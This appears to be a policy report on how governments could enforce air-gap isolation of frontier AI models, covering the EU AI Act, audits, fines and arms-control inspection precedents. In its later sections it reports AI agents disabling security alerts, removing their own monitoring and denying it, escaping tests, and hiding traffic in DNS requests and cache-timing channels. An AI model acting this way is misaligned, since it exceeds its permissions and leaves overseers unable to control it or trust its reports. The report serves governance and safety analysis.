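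A secret order with worldwide effects may also lead other countries to reduce their dependence on American AI. According to the National Law Review, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at a G7 lunch in June that an American government able to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm both the economies that rely on American AI and the American companies. If customers move to models outside American jurisdiction, the next order will protect fewer people.

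The Atlantic Council recommends that the US government publish its criteria for restricting a model, find in writing that the harm is broad and continuing, notify Congress within 48 hours, and let the restriction expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal. Published criteria would also help an isolation rule. It is reasonable to make a government show continuing harm before it withdraws a popular product, but the same requirement would defeat the purpose of isolation, which is to prevent the first attack.

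### What the EU can compel

Few frontier developers are incorporated in the European Union, so incorporation gives it little authority over them. According to the National Law Review, France's Mistral is the only company outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. The EU therefore relies mainly on developers wanting to sell there.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

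Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models give the Commission no power to raid a data centre. European officials can inspect AI products, including those a developer builds on its own model, but they cannot do so in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

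Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that the Act is sufficient, partly because it covers a model's whole life cycle, according to an Arabic report by Arab48 (2026). She also cites the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts. In late August, the Commission started requesting safety information from about ten companies with the most advanced models, and copyright information from about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received requests. The requests do not imply that any of them broke the law.

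Her claim is strongest for models that companies sell in the EU. Their developers' duties to manage risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents cover development as well as sale, so the Commission can ask how a developer contained a model during training in Texas. If the Commission's own evaluation raised serious concerns, it could arguably demand that the developer isolate the model to reduce the risk. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it and ban the model from the EU market, but the model could stay online in Texas.

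A model that its developer uses only internally may be outside the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this an open question and describes several ways in which the Act could apply. It could apply if the developer puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, for example by giving its European staff an internal coding agent. The staff's use could also make the company a "deployer" located in the EU. The Act could also apply if the developer runs the system abroad and sends its output to a European office.

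These arguments concern AI systems, meaning models and the software around them. The duties for the models themselves begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market. Pistillo's main answer is Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act that treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

The same recital excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts AI made solely for scientific research, and research and testing before release. Pistillo reads these exemptions narrowly and leans towards the view that the Act covers internal use, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite.

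Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act applies only if there is some activity in the EU. It would probably not cover a developer that trained a model in Texas, used it only there and sent none of its output to the EU. The duties would apply if the developer later sold the model in the EU, but by then it might have used the model internally for a long time. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

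Virkkunen is therefore right that the EU can question and punish companies that want European customers. The Act is much weaker against the kind of accident that happened in 2026, when unreleased models escaped from tests. If such a model attacked a European hospital from a cluster in Texas, the EU would be in state D's position and need American help to stop it.

### Britain's access to American models

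Even a close ally may be refused access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

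Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 and offered no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The institute had no legal right to insist, because developers had always given it early access voluntarily. The White House's request likewise had no published order behind it.

The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a report on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

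Foreign inspectors might meet more resistance than the institute did, because they would have to enter a data centre, whereas the institute can test a model remotely. But their work is less sensitive in one respect, because they can trace cables without learning which attacks a new model can carry out. Testers do learn this, and the White House wanted to be the first to use that information. A government that refused to share its models might therefore still let foreigners check that the models are isolated, but no government has yet had to make that choice.

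### Moving to a lenient state

A common objection to strict national rules is that companies will move their computers to states with weaker rules. This happened after China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July, while the US share rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August. By September, China's share was back up to 22 per cent, most likely because miners there had resumed in secret.

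Some AI developers have also moved their work abroad to avoid a rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They rented servers there with American chips that they could not easily get in China. A developer could move data to a lenient state in the same way.

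A frontier training cluster is much harder to move than a Bitcoin mine. Mining machines work independently and can stop whenever electricity is scarce, but a training run needs thousands of linked chips to work together for weeks. A 300-megawatt site running all year would use 2.6 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly as much as Malta uses. Few small states have that much power to spare, and a new site of this size usually takes more than a year to build.

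The new site would also need chips. Under the US rules of November 2026, many data centres abroad need a licence to receive advanced ones, and Washington could make isolation a condition of the licence. A January 2026 rule already attaches a condition to chip sales, requiring cloud companies that receive certain chips in China to promise not to transfer weights trained on them. The National Law Review says that national AI programmes elsewhere still depend on Nvidia's chips and mostly on American partners. But the licence requirement would be an obstacle only if the United States supported the isolation rule, and the Trump administration opposes binding AI regulation.

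A developer that moves its cluster to a lenient state will probably still want to sell in the United States, Europe and Japan, whose governments could demand proof that it trained and tested the model in isolation. That proof would have to come from inspectors admitted by the lenient state. If that state admitted none, the importing governments could treat the model as non-compliant.

The rule's scope also affects how much a developer gains by moving. If the rule applied only to data centres in the United States, a company could keep its researchers in California and have them use a connected cluster abroad. If it applied to American companies wherever they operate, the company would have to move its headquarters too, and probably many of its staff and investors.

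These obstacles make it much harder to move training abroad than to move a finished model. Someone who already has the weights can rent one server abroad within minutes, without building a power supply or reaching the US licensing threshold. Customers can then use the model online from almost anywhere. A state that objected could block the service at home but would need the host state's help to disconnect the server.

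For training, the most important lenient states would be the United States and China. If either stayed out of an isolation rule, its developers could keep their clusters, electricity and home customers without moving. Other governments could do little more than fine those developers or close their own markets to them.

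## Costs, penalties and agreements between states

A fine changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects to lose more by breaking the rule than by keeping it. Isolation slows research and takes away online customers, and a developer may suspect that its rivals are not isolating their own models. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the US broadcaster NPR thought the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind.

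### What isolation costs a developer

A strict air gap rules out remote login, so a company would have to persuade sought-after researchers to move near its clusters, or build the clusters near the cities where they live. Steven Adler's remark about research teams in Iowa describes this problem. OpenAI has avoided it by keeping a route into the cluster that an air gap would have closed. Its researchers still run their experiments remotely while the models see only stored web pages, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*.

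Adler doubted the value of isolation for a company acting alone. Such a company bears the full burden, while its rivals work as before and their models can still attack other people's computers. If a binding rule applied to every developer, none would fall behind, though each would still have to move its researchers.

Interrupted training is also expensive. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause after the escape of 20 September lasted eleven days, and OpenAI gave up training the model that had escaped, according to Clubic. At the rental price used earlier, $2.50 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for eleven days would cost $66 million. But OpenAI stopped these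 runs to repair its barriers, so the expense was partly due to failed containment. A company that had built a disconnected cluster from the start might not have needed to pause.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and frontier models in use inside the company. It has since extended that coverage, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the process being monitored, according to a rough figure from 0dev, a secondary source. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips in constant use would take about $440 million worth of compute a year. OpenAI has also reserved "substantial compute" for continuous red-teaming, according to its October statement in ETV Bharat. An air gap might reduce these costs, because an undetected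 attack inside a closed cluster could do less damage outside, but the company would still need to check whether a model was tampering with its own training.

Models may also learn less well offline. InfoCom notes that it is uncertain whether stored pages and simulations will work as well for training as the open web.

For a company that sells online access, however, lost revenue would probably be the largest cost. After the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, security specialists advised business customers to build systems that let them switch models, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. One specialist suggested combining frontier models with older and open-weight ones. The resulting suspension lasted less than three weeks. If a developer had to take a model offline permanently, customers who had followed this advice could leave quickly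 and would have little reason to return.

Some customers would accept an isolated service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for running models behind data diodes, secure enough to protect the weights from the most advanced state attackers. RAND says operators could build such centres today with proven technology. But their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The protection against theft would offset part of a developer's cost, but the developer could not run a mass-market chatbot from such a centre.

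### When a penalty deters

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company obeys a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the enforcer detects a breach and imposes the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

A hypothetical firm with a turnover of $40 billion would owe $1.2 billion if it were fined 3 per cent of its turnover, the same rate as in the EU's AI Act. If it had a 10 per cent chance of paying the fine, the expected cost of a breach would be $120 million. A chance that low is plausible, since twelve random inspections a year would catch a three-day connection only 9 per cent of the time if it left no traces.

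The firm takes in about $110 million a day, so the expected fine equals roughly 26 hours of sales. Suppose connecting a covered model to the internet raised the firm's annual turnover by 1 per cent, and half of the extra money was profit. The firm would gain $200 million, which is more than the expected fine, so it would break the rule if it cared only about money.

| Gain from the breach | Detection chance needed if the fine is $1.2 billion | Fine needed if the detection chance is 10% |
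|---|---|---|
| $50 million | More than 4% | More than $500 million |
| $200 million | More than 17% | More than $2 billion |
| $600 million | More than 50% | More than $6 billion |
| $2 billion | No detection chance is high enough | More than $20 billion |

A government can raise either the chance of detection or the fine. Better detection costs public money, while a higher fine costs the government little but may be hard to collect. A fine of $20 billion would be half the firm's yearly turnover, so a court might reduce it or the firm might go bankrupt. Daily fines like those in the AI Kill Switch Act put pressure on a company that refuses to disconnect, but at $2 million a day, a three-day breach would cost only $6 million.

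A government could also suspend the firm's sales. A thirty-day suspension would cost the firm about $3.3 billion in turnover, almost three times the fine. But hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on the service, so the firm may expect the government to give way. The threat is more believable if customers can switch to another supplier's model, because the government can then suspend one supplier without stopping their work.

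The formula leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and criminal charges against managers, which companies also fear and which increase the real penalty. It also leaves out delay, which weakens the deterrent because a fine may arrive years later, after the managers responsible have left with their bonuses.

It also assumes that somebody weighed the breach in advance, but most known failures in 2026 were accidents. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's risk framework before leaving the company, blamed "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He wants several layers of safeguards, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that one human error does not cause a disaster.

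A penalty can reduce accidental breaches by making precautions worth their cost. Suppose that checks costing $10 million a year would cut a firm's annual chance of a breach from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent and the expected fine is $120 million per breach, the checks would save the firm an average of $18 million a year in fines, so it should pay for them. If the chance of detection fell to 5 per cent, the checks would save only $9 million a year, and a firm that considered only fines would not pay for them.

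### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control the companies promised. They will monitor models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor will assess them. The team and the auditor will both report to an independent committee of each company's board.

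On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

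The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. None of the dated commitments requires isolation. The closest is a promise of controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", but using a connection that the company has approved would probably not count as unexpected. The commitment is still useful because it could have made the companies look for the forgotten connections of 2026.

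The Accord is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring, its text suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The formal penalty in the deterrence formula is therefore zero, so the signatories' main reasons to comply are their reputations and their relations with the government. Some evidence suggests that promises alone are not enough. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

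Good relations with the government matter to these companies. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim took this as the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime in practice. A company that needs informal approval for its next product has a strong reason to keep other promises. But although officials can see whether a product has gone on sale, they cannot see whether a training cluster has a forgotten link to the internet.

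The signatories will also meet regularly under the Accord to set standards. These meetings could solve the problem Adler described, because the companies could agree to bear the costs of isolation together. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law requiring isolation would reduce this risk, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves.

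### Audit laws and the US standards institute

Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making safety audits compulsory under SB 315. California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. Compulsory audits would help to enforce isolation only if auditors tested the networks directly. An auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers would probably have approved the environment that Anthropic and Irregular believed to be offline. Illinois can set conditions for companies that do business there, but its officials cannot force their way into a cluster in Texas.

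The usual problem with private auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) warns that auditors could become rubber stamps if lawmakers design the system badly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license such auditors, an auditor who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. That power would help enforce an isolation rule, but a model with an open connection could do a great deal of damage in 72 hours.

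A government body could inspect companies without depending on their fees. The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Sexton considers its budget of $15 million a year too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million. He also notes that developers can withdraw from voluntary review at any time.

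An isolation rule would need many more people on site than model testing does. If an inspector cost $200,000 a year, including travel and support, the institute's entire budget would pay for 75. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes five people, so 75 could cover 15 sites. A budget of $100 million would cover 100 sites if the institute did nothing else.

The institute's independence is another concern. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An inspector who reports to politicians may be pressed to overlook a favoured company's breach or to look harder at a company that has fallen out with them. Sexton raises the same worry about the June order against Anthropic, arguing that OpenAI's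 GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but was treated very differently.

### What effective compliance regimes have in common

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven regimes that American regulators and industry bodies use to enforce security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a regime needs an institution with the authority and resources to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and the means to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

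The table compares four approaches to AI security. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has yet tried all four on AI developers.

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
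| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The Accord falls between the last two. It provides for outside auditors, as a certification scheme would, but it has no certificate to withdraw. In the industry scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, a company that failed could lose its certification, and the organisers would publish the failure. Under the Accord, companies set their own minimum standards, so a signatory could satisfy its auditor by choosing easy ones.

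No American arrangement yet has all four elements that RAND identified, at least for isolation. The standards institute has expertise but little money and no power to compel compliance. Illinois requires verification through a safety audit, but the audit does not by itself oblige anyone to disconnect a model. The White House has shown it can stop a release within hours, but it has not published requirements that companies could follow in advance.

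Mitch and colleagues accept that heavy requirements could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. They think government enforcement makes sense for policymakers who believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but that those who see smaller risks could reasonably choose a lighter scheme. An isolation rule is one of the more expensive options, so it is hard to justify without believing that catastrophic harm is possible. Based on RAND's ratings, anyone who does believe this should find self-regulation inadequate.

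### Why a state might cheat

Governments face a similar calculation, but no court can reliably make them pay a fine. NDTV reported that the Trump administration opposes binding rules amid fierce competition with China. Even a government that favoured an isolation rule would worry that its rival might agree to the rule and then secretly connect its models.

Two states can each have a reason to break the rule even though both would be better off if both complied. Suppose each state gets 3 units in a month when both comply. If one secretly breaks the rule while the other complies, the one that breaks it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. Whatever its rival does, a state does better that month by breaking the rule (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). A state might therefore cheat only because it fears that the other is cheating.

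Verification can make keeping the rule the better choice for a state if the agreement lasts. If two rival states both keep the rule for 24 months, each gets 72 units. If one cheats from the first day, it gets 5 units a month until its rival finds out after T months, then 1 unit a month once both abandon the rule. Its total is 5T + (24 − T), or 24 + 4T, which is more than 72 only if T is more than 12. Checks that uncover cheating in less than a year are therefore enough to make it a losing choice. The units are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. The enforcer doesn't have to prevent every breach between states if it can find sustained cheating before the cheat has gained much.

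In some ways, states have less reason to cheat on an isolation rule than on a limit on training, because a state that isolates its most powerful models can still keep and improve them. Isolation also helps protect the models' weights from foreign spies and the state's own hospitals from accidents involving the models. A government may therefore want its developers to isolate their models whatever its rival does.

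An agreement between states would be hard to apply to intelligence services. A service that wants to use a model to break into foreign networks has to connect it to them, and it will not let foreign inspectors watch. States could exempt such operations, but then each could describe any connection it wanted to keep as an intelligence operation. Without an exemption, the states with the most skilled cyber forces have a strong reason to stay out of the agreement, or to sign it and cheat.

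In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. They also want policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. Good verification serves both aims, because a cautious state can comply without having to trust its rival. They also advise extending the American lead over China, which is harder to combine with an agreement. They argue that a larger lead would provide more time and give the United States more influence in negotiations. But it could also make China more reluctant to accept a rule, since a state that is behind may see restrictions and inspections as a way of keeping it behind.

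After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported, with another exchange planned by November. A staffed channel would be useful if a model escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other. By comparison, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went unread for about a day and a half. But neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges either government to isolate a model or admit an inspector.

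### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons inspection

Weapons inspectors have long worked in states that the inspectors' own governments distrust. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, a target based on the time needed to turn it into a weapon.

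Accounting for plutonium works because a kilogram of it can be in only one place, so if some is missing, the books no longer balance. Someone who steals a model's weights only copies them, so an inspector who counts the files in a data centre will find nothing missing. Uranium enrichment also leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, while a cable that has since been unplugged may leave no trace except in records the operator controls. Chips are a better equivalent of plutonium, since they are physical objects that few factories can make, but counting them does not show whether they are connected.

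Nuclear inspectors have also struggled with undeclared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while they inspected the material it had declared. Governments responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. An isolation agreement that covered only declared clusters would have the same weakness as the earlier nuclear inspections.

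When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a violation, it cannot punish the state. It reports to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after a long dispute over inspections, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto measures against itself. The five recognised nuclear powers also do not face the same obligatory inspections as other states. An isolation rule would have to reverse this arrangement, because it most needs to bind the states with the most powerful models.

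The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel for AI in one respect, because it covers private factories that make chemicals for ordinary purposes. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Even so, investigators concluded that Syria's air force used chemical weapons again after the country joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

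Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. That state is not allowed to refuse, but it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, and it can cover sensitive equipment. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. The delay may be too short to clean up a chemical plant thoroughly, but a data centre operator could unplug a cable in minutes. Challenge inspections of data centres would therefore depend on seals and continuously recording cameras installed beforehand.

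The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles may be a better precedent for checking isolation. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while their counterparts watched a plant in Utah. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and inspected some of them, but did not need to know everything that went on inside the plants. Inspectors could watch the boundary of an AI cluster in a similar way, but they could not ignore small data transfers as the missile inspectors ignored small vehicles, because a harmful command can fit into a few bytes.

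Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Three narrower rules

A government that could not enforce isolation for every covered model might choose a rule that requires checking fewer places or makes cheating less rewarding.

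| Where isolation would apply | What inspectors would check | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing only | Training clusters and test environments, including contractors' | Released models, models in use inside the company, and stolen copies |
| Large licensed sites only | Every site above a size limit | Small clusters and single servers |
| Every covered model until a regulator accepts a safety case | The air gap at first, then the evidence for a safe connection | The physical gap, once the regulator is satisfied |

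If the rule required isolation only during training and testing, developers could still sell their models online, so they would gain much less by breaking it. If the gain fell from $200 million to $50 million, the hypothetical fine would deter a developer at a detection chance of just over 4 per cent instead of 17. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. The narrower rule would also have covered many of the failures of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

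The rule would not cover models that a company's own staff use for everyday work. In early October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent doing internal programming at OpenAI disabled alerts to the security team. A GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. According to Clubic, OpenAI concluded that both agents had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. Neither agent was in training or under test, so the rule would not have required either to run offline. Companies would also have an incentive to describe testing as internal use.

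If the rule applied only to large licensed sites, inspectors would have a list of places to check. Sites above 10 megawatts are relatively easy to find, and there are at most about 1,325 of them worldwide. A regulator could also threaten to withdraw a licence worth far more than a fine. But a company could divide its equipment among sites just below the limit, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights could legally run the model online from a single server. A government could ban this by forbidding covered models anywhere except at licensed sites. The enforcer would still seldom find such a server, but it could prosecute the owner after an incident.

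The rule would be cheapest to police if it combined the two limits and required isolation only for training and testing at large sites. But a testing contractor such as Irregular does not need to host the model, so its test environment may be far too small to need a licence, which would leave it outside the rule. The size limit should therefore apply to training clusters but not to test environments.

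Because isolation is expensive, a temporary rule would let developers earn permission to end it. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) proposes a similar temporary default. OpenAI already uses safety cases to decide whether its frontier training and evaluation can proceed securely. Under a binding rule, someone other than the developer would have to accept the safety case.

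OpenAI's recent experience suggests how hard that decision would be. Its red-teaming agents found no easy route to the internet, but they did find previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, which separate programs sharing one computer. Engadget reported that they could also pass messages to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed or reported many of these flaws. A regulator could see this as proof that the testing works, or as a warning that the next, more capable model will find flaws this one missed, so developers would have to make a new case for each model.

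The regulator would also have to ask how quickly staff could stop a model if the barriers failed. On 20 September, the escaping model hid questions in requests to the system that translates website names into addresses, and received answers from a public chatbot. According to Clubic, OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert less than twelve minutes after the first answer, and a reviewer responded three minutes later. But the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A safety case that relied on human reviewers would have to show that they could stop a model faster.
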